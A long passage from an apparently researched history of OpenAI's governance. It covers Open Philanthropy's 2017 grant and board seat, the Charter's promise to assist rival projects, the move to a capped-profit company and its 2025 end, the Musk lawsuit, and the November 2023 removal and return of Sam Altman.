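The friendships also make it difficult to tell what the board seat added. Karnofsky and OpenAI's leaders were arguing about AI long before the grant. According to To Vima, Brockman said at the house in early 2016 that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish predictions, and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman also became interested in some of the ideas behind effective altruism through Karnofsky, who didn't need Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to have that sort of influence.

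### Karnofsky and the for-profit plan

The best evidence of Karnofsky using his position comes from September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing whether to turn it into a business. On 22 September, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, emailed him a summary of what Sam Altman had told her. She wrote that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman, she wrote, "threw out a $100M figure". The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

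This is third-hand, since Zilis was repeating Altman's account of Karnofsky's views, and the figure seems to have been Altman's. Altman also had a reason at the time to make donations sound plausible. Two days earlier Musk had broken off the talks and refused to give any more money until the others committed to the nonprofit. By the morning of the 22nd Brockman and Sutskever had said they wanted to keep the nonprofit. If Karnofsky had complained to them earlier, he may have strengthened their resolve, but Musk's threat is enough to explain why they gave up the plan.

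A further $100 million would have been more than three times the original grant, but it would not have solved OpenAI's problem as its leaders saw it. They had concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and at even one billion a year the money would have lasted about five weeks. An effective altruist donor could give them a reason to delay becoming a business, but not enough money to avoid becoming one.

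### The succession of directors

| Director | On the board | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 to 2021 | Co-founder of GiveWell and head of Open Philanthropy |
| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 to November 2023 | Served on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 to November 2023 | Led an effective altruism group as a student in Melbourne; worked at Open Philanthropy |
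| Paul Christiano | Since September 2026 | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |

Karnofsky stayed on the board after the three-year grant ended. He left in 2021, when his wife and brother-in-law were launching Anthropic, which would have made it hard for him to remain a director of its main rival. Toner joined the same year. By then she was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group that Open Philanthropy had helped start with $55 million. Open Philanthropy's description of the 2017 grant does not mention any right to choose Karnofsky's successor, but the board kept a connection to the foundation after he left.

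The three directors' ties to effective altruism differed in strength. Karnofsky ran the movement's largest funder and had joined the board as part of its grant to OpenAI. Toner was a former employee of that funder, with her own expertise in AI policy and China. McCauley helped govern an effective altruist charity, but no funder had put her on OpenAI's board. The three probably shared more assumptions about extinction risk than three directors picked at random from Silicon Valley would have, but it would be a mistake to treat them as delegates who took instructions from a movement.

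Directors with ties to effective altruism were always a minority on the board. In March 2018, after Musk's departure, Zilis described Adam D'Angelo as the "potential fifth" director, so Karnofsky had roughly one vote in five. A year later, two of the eight directors had clear ties to effective altruism. However, the voting rules favored directors without a financial stake in OpenAI's new company, according to a draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk in March 2019. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Directors without a stake therefore had the most influence in the disputes that Open Philanthropy cared about.

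McCauley and Toner left the board after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly three years later, Christiano, who was also named in the 2017 disclosures, joined the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to the foundation, he led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company, but he is only a non-voting observer on the commercial arm's board.

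In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI within three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. Karnofsky had joined the board for much the same reason. Unlike Karnofsky's appointment, Christiano's followed from a promise OpenAI had made to California's attorney general to add a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* notes that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline, and the campaigners think the timing looks like public relations in the middle of an uproar over safety. That may be true of OpenAI's motives, but appointing a director who publishes such estimates would have been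 risky if OpenAI only wanted good publicity.

### The promise in the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a year after Karnofsky joined the board. Its four headings are broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Under long-term safety, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, which was an unusual commitment for a technology company.

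The promise addressed the problem of racing. Suppose one lab is about to build AGI and OpenAI is six months behind. The leader can spend at most six months on safety tests before OpenAI overtakes it, and it may spend less because it can't be sure how close OpenAI is. If OpenAI stands down, the leader can take as long as its lead over the next competitor allows, and OpenAI's researchers can help with the tests. The benefit depends on who that next competitor is. If a reckless company is also six months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the leader no extra time, though the additional staff might still be useful.

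OpenAI gave a "typical" trigger, which was that the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It would work out the details case by case. Before the promise applied, then, OpenAI would have to decide that:

1. the other project had good enough values;
2. it took safety seriously enough;
3. it was ahead of OpenAI;
4. it was more likely than not to succeed within about two years.

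OpenAI named nobody else to make these judgements, and a lab's leaders are prone to get them wrong. They know their own safety work best and see their rivals' failings more easily than their own. They can also keep the third condition from being met by staying ahead. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter therefore gave OpenAI a reason to race hard until a trustworthy rival was clearly winning, and then to stop competing.

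For a while, the Charter was more than a public statement. In the March 2019 draft announcement, OpenAI said that the new company's primary legal duty was to advance the Charter's aims, and that all investors and employees had to agree to this even at the expense of their stakes. OpenAI was prepared to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing. The nonprofit board therefore had the authority to keep the promise, but the leader of another lab had no way to hold OpenAI to it.

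### Who wrote it

OpenAI credits no individual authors for the Charter, only feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Amodei appears to have been one of the main contributors. To Vima reports that he was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the Charter, among other things, though Brockman had contributed less to it than Amodei had. Altman emailed a nearly final draft to Musk on 2 April 2018, and Musk replied within the hour that it sounded fine. The draft defined AGI by its performance at "economically-valuable creative work", and OpenAI removed the word "creative" before publication.

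Much of the Charter is close to what Open Philanthropy wanted. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, which matched the foundation's position on openness, and promised to share more research on safety and policy. Karnofsky's board seat may have contributed to this, but the similarity alone doesn't prove it.

On 31 January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he thought, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to be known for a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. He thought it should lose to a rival rather than destroy the world in a close race. This is the idea behind the Charter's promise, and Brockman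 wrote it down ten weeks before the Charter was published. He was a co-founder who had started in business, and he was not seen as a representative of effective altruism.

Brockman may not have meant all of it, since he was trying to keep Musk's support and the moral high ground was also useful for recruiting. He had picked up some of his ideas from Karnofsky at the house. The promise most likely grew out of conversations among people who already shared a fear of racing, some of them effective altruists. Karnofsky could have contributed to them both as a director and as Amodei's housemate and brother-in-law.

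### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI has never announced that it was going to stop competing with another lab and help it instead, and there is no public sign that it came close. For the first few years, no lab was near enough to AGI for the promise to apply. Since then the obvious candidate has been Anthropic, a rival whose founders include the man who did much of the work on the Charter. The promise was supposed to prevent a race, but Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split between the two companies has led to a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

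The trigger may no longer be remote. Christiano cites a prediction by OpenAI that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Automating AI research isn't the same as meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, and "might" is weaker than better-than-even. But if OpenAI believes its forecast, it should at least have a view on whether a competitor could get there first and whether it would help that competitor, and it hasn't published one.

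Its leaders have instead talked about the promise less and less. In February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman still listed the clause among the arrangements meant to give OpenAI good incentives. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company that April without mentioning the promise. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That falls short of the 2018 promise to stop competing, because a company can collaborate in this way and then resume the race.

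By 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman were writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress", gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Their argument has merit, because a lab that hands its staff and chips to the leader makes the leader more powerful, and OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop any one company from controlling AGI. The 2018 Charter included concerns about both racing and concentrated power, but did not explain what to do when they conflicted.

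Keeping the promise would be a very clear case of an ideologically driven decision, because OpenAI would be giving up an enormous prize over a belief about risk. But OpenAI sacrificed little by making the promise in April 2018, when it had no product to withdraw and no outside shareholders to disappoint.

### What the seat achieved

Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI was a negative force. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whichever company would have taken its place. He also treated the grant as a separate question from OpenAI's overall effect on the world, since much of the grant's purpose was to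 let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

This is a reasonable defence of trying, but it doesn't include a decision that came out differently because he was there. People close to the foundation have said that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. According to one second-hand account, there were also positive changes that confidentiality agreements keep secret. That could well be true, because directors do most of their work in private. Outsiders can't check it, though, and Open Philanthropy had itself proposed a stricter standard in 2017. The first question for its follow-up was whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It planned yearly informal reviews and a deeper one after three years, but no answer has become public.

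Critics say the grant did harm by speeding up the race. OpenAI already existed, but $30 million buys a lot of experiments. One critic compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has a 1% chance of an impressive result that brings in the next investor. On those invented figures, OpenAI's donors paid for 135 draws, which give a 74% chance of at least one success. Without the grant there would have been 105 draws and a 65% chance, so the grant would have added nine percentage points, a large effect for one donor.

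The calculation assumes that nobody would have replaced the money. Defenders think that without the grant other donors would have given more, or OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner. When Musk withheld his donations in 2017, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries and operations, which gives their view some support. It is hard to believe that a lab with OpenAI's researchers would have closed for lack of $10 million a year. If OpenAI would have become a business a year earlier without Open Philanthropy, the grant may even have slowed it slightly.

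The complaint about legitimacy is more serious. Open Philanthropy hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would make work on AI risk more respectable. The partnership also made OpenAI more respectable to people who worried about AI risk, some of whom went to work there. One defender of the grant thinks that the $30 million itself barely affected the pace of AI, but that employees with effective altruist or longtermist motives may have brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He doubts that most of them joined because of the grant, and he still considers it a very good grant because of the influence it bought.

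A rough calculation shows how much influence that would take. Suppose AGI built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and OpenAI has a 30% chance of building AGI first. Bringing AGI forward by a month then adds about 0.17 percentage points to the risk. To cancel this out, Karnofsky would have had to make OpenAI's own AGI about 3% safer, lowering its chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.4%. If the grant brought AGI forward by six months, he would have had to make it about 17% safer. A 3% improvement seems achievable for an active director with a good argument and a friendly board, but a 17% improvement would require changes large enough that outsiders should be able to see some of them.

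Karnofsky's four years on the board had few visible effects. OpenAI did alignment research, but Christiano and Amodei were already there when the grant began. Karnofsky had wanted to encourage policy thinking such as the autumn 2017 proposal that OpenAI act as a coordinator between AI companies and the US government, but that proposal came from an adviser Amodei had hired. The Charter fits Karnofsky's aims, but several people who helped to shape it held views that fit them too. He was still on the board in March 2019, when OpenAI created a company for outside investors, a modified version of what had irked him in 2017.

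## How the need for capital changed OpenAI's structure and pace

OpenAI's turn from a charity into a business began with a change of mind about how much computing power it needed. In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever thought the lab needed ideas more than massive computing clusters. By 12 June 2017, he was telling Elon Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Earlier clusters could run many small experiments at once but couldn't speed up a single large one, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, and Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger.

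He set out what this meant for OpenAI in a memo of 12 July, one of the documents in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, he wrote, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. Faster hardware would therefore allow bigger breakthroughs. OpenAI was still missing several key ideas, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, just as physicists would soon understand the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. He wanted OpenAI to:

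- go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips on which labs train AI, as soon as possible;
- grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020;
- spend exponentially more on hardware each year, until it built AGI with less than $10 billion of it;
- secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a startup called Cerebras.

Sutskever's belief in scale has held up much better than his dates. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

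The first step was cheap, at no more than $12 million for the GPUs and about half that to run them for a year. The problem was the $10 billion, which was about 74 times what donors gave the nonprofit in its first eight years.

The founders began to discuss a new structure the next day. After meeting with Musk, Greg Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit that also made hardware in 2018, and eventually turn into a government project. He wrote two question marks in place of a date for the last step. At that point, he seems to have seen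 the company as a stage on the way to public control.

### The quarrel over control

On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent six weeks negotiating the terms of a company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50% to 60% of the shares. Under his plan of 13 September, he could appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman would hold the other three seats. He promised that his control would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps sixteen people, when his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add a new one. Any two could therefore block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked.

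Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, for the new OpenAI. According to Brockman's notes of a call that month, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Sutskever suggested that the mission should be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", and Musk liked the idea of a new entity bound to the mission. "Ex risk" means existential risk, so the fear that effective altruists shared was part of the plan for a company, even though Holden Karnofsky disliked the move.

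The talks failed on 20 September, when Sutskever and Brockman wrote that the structure could give Musk absolute control of AGI. They also didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They criticised themselves for letting the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and wrote that they hadn't pushed Musk on control because they thought their shares were good enough. This admission is among the better evidence of their motives, because it embarrassed them and they weren't trying to win a lawsuit when they wrote it.

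Musk stopped funding OpenAI and the others went back to the nonprofit, at least officially. Brockman estimated that they would need at most $150 million for 2018, more than the nonprofit would raise in total by 2024. Musk was sure they would fail. According to Brockman's notes of a November conversation, Musk said that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a $10 billion figure. He also complained that "dustin", probably Dustin Moskovitz, had donated but didn't show up in person.

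Musk's alternative was to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. By OpenAI's account, he offered the lab an immediate budget of a billion dollars if it joined. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, argued for this on 31 January 2018. He estimated that DeepMind might be costing Google half a billion dollars a year, a small sum for a company that earned about $20 billion. He argued that if OpenAI kept publishing but could not compete at that scale, it might just be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any new method and run it on far more machines. Karpathy thought Tesla could become OpenAI's "cash cow". He also considered an independent for-profit, but worried that building a product would distract from research and that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction.

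OpenAI's staff did not want to work for Tesla. For a few months the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency. Altman told Musk that the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the plan, and by the end of January Musk had rejected it as a threat to OpenAI's credibility. Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board in February.

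Musk and Altman gave different accounts of these months at the 2026 trial. Musk said he could have accepted a small for-profit arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", according to Quartz (2026). Altman testified that Musk wanted control that would pass to his children after his death, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The emails support Altman's claim that Musk wanted control, at least at the start, since Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". They also show that Brockman and Sutskever agreed with Musk that OpenAI needed a company, and came close to accepting his terms.

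### How the capped-profit company worked

By March 2018, Altman had a new idea to have four or five large companies invest in OpenAI, with each company's return capped at 50 times its investment. Shivon Zilis told Musk that the companies seemed willing to invest just to gain access to the technology. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company a year later, the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

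Suppose a fund invests $10 million in the first round. It can receive no more than $1 billion, and anything further that its share earns belongs to the nonprofit:

| Earnings on the fund's share | The fund receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap makes no difference until an investment has returned a hundredfold, and very few investments do. If OpenAI had been an ordinary successful software company, its investors would probably have done as well as they would have elsewhere. The cap was there in case OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI predicted in its draft announcement that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company owed to investors and employees, and the nonprofit would own the rest.

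The nonprofit board also controlled the company, and Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. On paper, this gave the board unusual power over investors.

A cap on profits doesn't slow a company down, and can make investors more impatient. Investors in an ordinary company may accept a delay if it leads to larger profits, but investors who expect to reach the cap can't receive more by waiting. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 billion is worth about $386 million today if it arrives in ten years and $149 million if it arrives in twenty.

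OpenAI adopted the new structure to keep up with its competitors' spending, not to avoid closing. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Nine days later Musk said it had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google unless it raised billions of dollars a year immediately. The draft announcement gave a similar reason for raising money, that OpenAI had to grow faster than planned because others in the field were spending exponentially more on compute.

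### Microsoft and ChatGPT

Even as a nonprofit, OpenAI depended on large technology companies for computing. In September 2016 Microsoft first offered to sell it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, if OpenAI would test Microsoft's products and "evangelize" them to other developers. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous. Within four days Microsoft had agreed to a $50 million version with no promotion. In December 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft from Google, the rival it had been founded to oppose.

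Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, added more in 2021, and announced a further investment in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. That brought its commitment to about $13 billion, nearly a hundred times what donors had given and more than Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI would cost. In return, OpenAI ran its computing on Microsoft's cloud and let Microsoft sell products based on its models. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

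In March 2019, OpenAI planned to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and to work out how to make money once it had created safe AGI. It allowed for some licensing income in the meantime. Fifteen months later, it began selling access to its language model GPT-3. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users.

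The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some executives had wanted to release ChatGPT quickly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. They also thought user feedback would help improve GPT-4, the more powerful model they were preparing. The first reason is an ordinary commercial motive, and the second resembles Altman's argument for gradual release. ChatGPT then increased OpenAI's need for capital, because the company had to pay for compute each time somebody used it.

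### The end of the cap

OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation's stake was worth around $130 billion. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years.

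Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all its investors and employees had added up to $200 billion, an invented figure. Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the nonprofit would have received:

| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
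| $270 billion | $70 billion | About $70 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $520 billion |

OpenAI had designed the cap for a world with AGI, then gave it up when its leaders thought AGI was close. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if it does as well as its founders hoped. The extra shares would make up some of that difference, but probably not all of it. However, the nonprofit now owns a valuable stake it can sell, while its claim to everything above the caps might never have paid anything.

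Investors wanted the change. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of its investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025. The money OpenAI raised under the profit cap was no longer enough, and the investors who could supply more had the bargaining power to get the cap removed.

The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee oversees the whole business. In principle, this gives it as much control as the old board had. But Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported in May 2026 that the foundation's and company's boards were identical except for one person, and described one overruling the other as only a theoretical possibility. Nearly all the directors who would have to put the mission ahead of profit were also responsible for the profit.

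### Brockman's journal

In September 2017, during the negotiations, Brockman wrote in his private journal that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers later obtained the journal for their lawsuit, and Fortune (2026) called it Musk's most damaging exhibit. Brockman testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

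In the entry for 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning the for-profit. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they did and became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

OpenAI argues that Musk quoted these lines out of context. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to leave for some time. They never accepted, and OpenAI says the entry shows them refusing to make a promise they might break. This is a fair reading of the line about lying, but it doesn't explain another passage, in which Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit. Zilis had emailed Musk in September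 that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge cited both Zilis's email and Brockman's note when she sent the case to trial.

In the same entry, Brockman ranked a for-profit with a suitable control structure first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and leaving to start something else third. If he had wanted money only for research, a well-funded nonprofit should have been just as good. He may have preferred a for-profit because it could make him wealthy. He may also have wanted to recruit researchers by offering them shares, since he wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

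Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He testified that he had never promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that its mission was larger than its structure. That is consistent with his emails from 2017, when he was willing to work within either a nonprofit or a for-profit. But the structure was the only part of the mission that a court or a donor could enforce, so if the mission is compatible with any structure, outsiders must trust the people in charge to stick to it.

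### Why Musk lost

The court tried three of Musk's claims. He argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders broke, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them to break the trust. He wanted as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their jobs, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. (Some reports put the sum at $150 billion.)

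These were hard claims for a donor to win. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Fortune that donors who dislike how a charity spends their money can generally only stop giving. The exception is fraud, where the charity lied to them when they gave, so Brockman's private thoughts mattered a great deal.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had filed his complaint on 5 August 2024 and an amended one that November. *Elon Musk has lost his lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2026) gives the cut-off dates:

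| Claim | Too late if the harm came before |
|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2022 |
| Microsoft's assistance | 14 November 2021 |

By August 2021 OpenAI had created the capped-profit company, taken its first $1 billion from Microsoft and started selling GPT-3. Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement of the company in March 2019, and Musk's only comment was that OpenAI should make clear he had no financial interest in it. He objected in October 2022, when he texted Altman that a $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch".

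The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and said a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The claim that OpenAI had breached a trust failed, as did the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026).

The jurors also heard a limited version of the fears that had led to OpenAI's founding. Gonzalez Rogers did not let Stuart Russell tell them that AGI might cause human extinction, because she thought the word "extinction" would prejudice them.

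### Four explanations for the turn to speed

The emails and the journal make it possible to compare four reasons why OpenAI became a company and sped up.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Documents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in scale | The founders look for a new structure as soon as they decide that AGI needs far more compute, and care more about the amount of money than its source | Sutskever's memos of June and July 2017; the talks about Cerebras, Tesla and a coin offering |
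| Rivalry with Google | They compare their resources with Google's, and hurry even when they have enough money to carry on | Sutskever's count of Google's GPUs; Musk's and Karpathy's emails of January 2018 |
| Personal gain | They want shares even if donors would pay for the research | Brockman's $1 billion entry and his ranking of the options; the letter of 20 September 2017 |
| Accelerationist conviction | They argue that speed is good in itself, or that delay costs lives | None of the released emails from 2017 and 2018 |

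Belief in scale best fits the order of events. The founders started talking about a new structure one day after Sutskever's memo, and the schemes they considered over the following year had little in common except that each might raise billions. But belief in scale does not explain the hurry. Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If hardware prices stayed the same, computing power that cost $10 billion one year would cost $1 billion the next and $100 million the year after. By that forecast, a nonprofit willing to wait two years could have bought it with donations.

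OpenAI couldn't wait if Google was going to build AGI first. Sutskever estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000 GPUs when OpenAI had 600, and Musk and Karpathy judged every plan by whether it could compete with Google. Sutskever and Brockman also feared that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they turned down Musk's terms because he might create one too. Ordinary business rivalry would explain the comparisons with Google, but it is less likely to explain why they risked losing their richest backer.

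Personal gain clearly mattered to Brockman, and by their own account it affected Sutskever's judgement too. It explains less about Altman, who told Musk in 2022 that he had never had equity in OpenAI, though people can also be motivated by power or fame. Greed also doesn't explain why the founders gave a nonprofit the right to overrule their investors, but it may help explain why they preferred a company even to a well-funded nonprofit.

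Accelerationist conviction is the explanation with the least support. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a close race, which is nearly the opposite of the accelerationist view. Altman's later argument about a compute overhang doesn't appear in these emails. Effective accelerationism appeared six months before ChatGPT, long after OpenAI had become a company and taken investment from Microsoft.

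OpenAI's founders feared AI in the wrong hands and believed that scale would make it more capable, which together gave them a reason to take investors' money. The investors then had their own reasons to want OpenAI to move quickly, whatever the founders believed. By the autumn of 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to a company that a nonprofit board of six people could still overrule.

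## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the chairman and only other director, from the board. By the following Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return, and only D'Angelo among the four would stay on the board.

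The vote succeeded only because the board had shrunk from nine members to six after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left earlier in 2023. A majority of six is four, so Sutskever needed all three directors who voted with him, and the same four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine. Lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

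### Friday to Wednesday

In an announcement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples, and they did not accuse Altman of endangering anyone or of moving too fast. They appealed to OpenAI's mission and Charter and noted that the independent directors held no equity.

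Altman learned of the decision on a video call a few minutes before it took effect. The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay in his job and report to her. Brockman quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Three senior researchers also resigned, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

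Microsoft, which had received little notice, spent the weekend trying to get Altman back, as did other investors and Murati. During his absence, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, as Fortune (2023) reported.

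On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They included Sutskever, who also publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday:

- Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his.
- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined him.
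- Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Shear, who had been in charge for about two days, called this the route that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended and three more directors joined.

At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that he returned at the old board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him about his conditions, which included removing the directors and vetting their replacements with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The board may well have invited him, but it did so under pressure, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave.

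### The case that effective altruists removed an accelerationist

Many people concluded that effective altruists had removed an accelerationist. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had helped govern an effective altruist charity. They cast half the votes against Altman. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, seemed to have this theory in mind when she questioned Sutskever in 2025. She asked him about Toner, then Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, and finally Anthropic.

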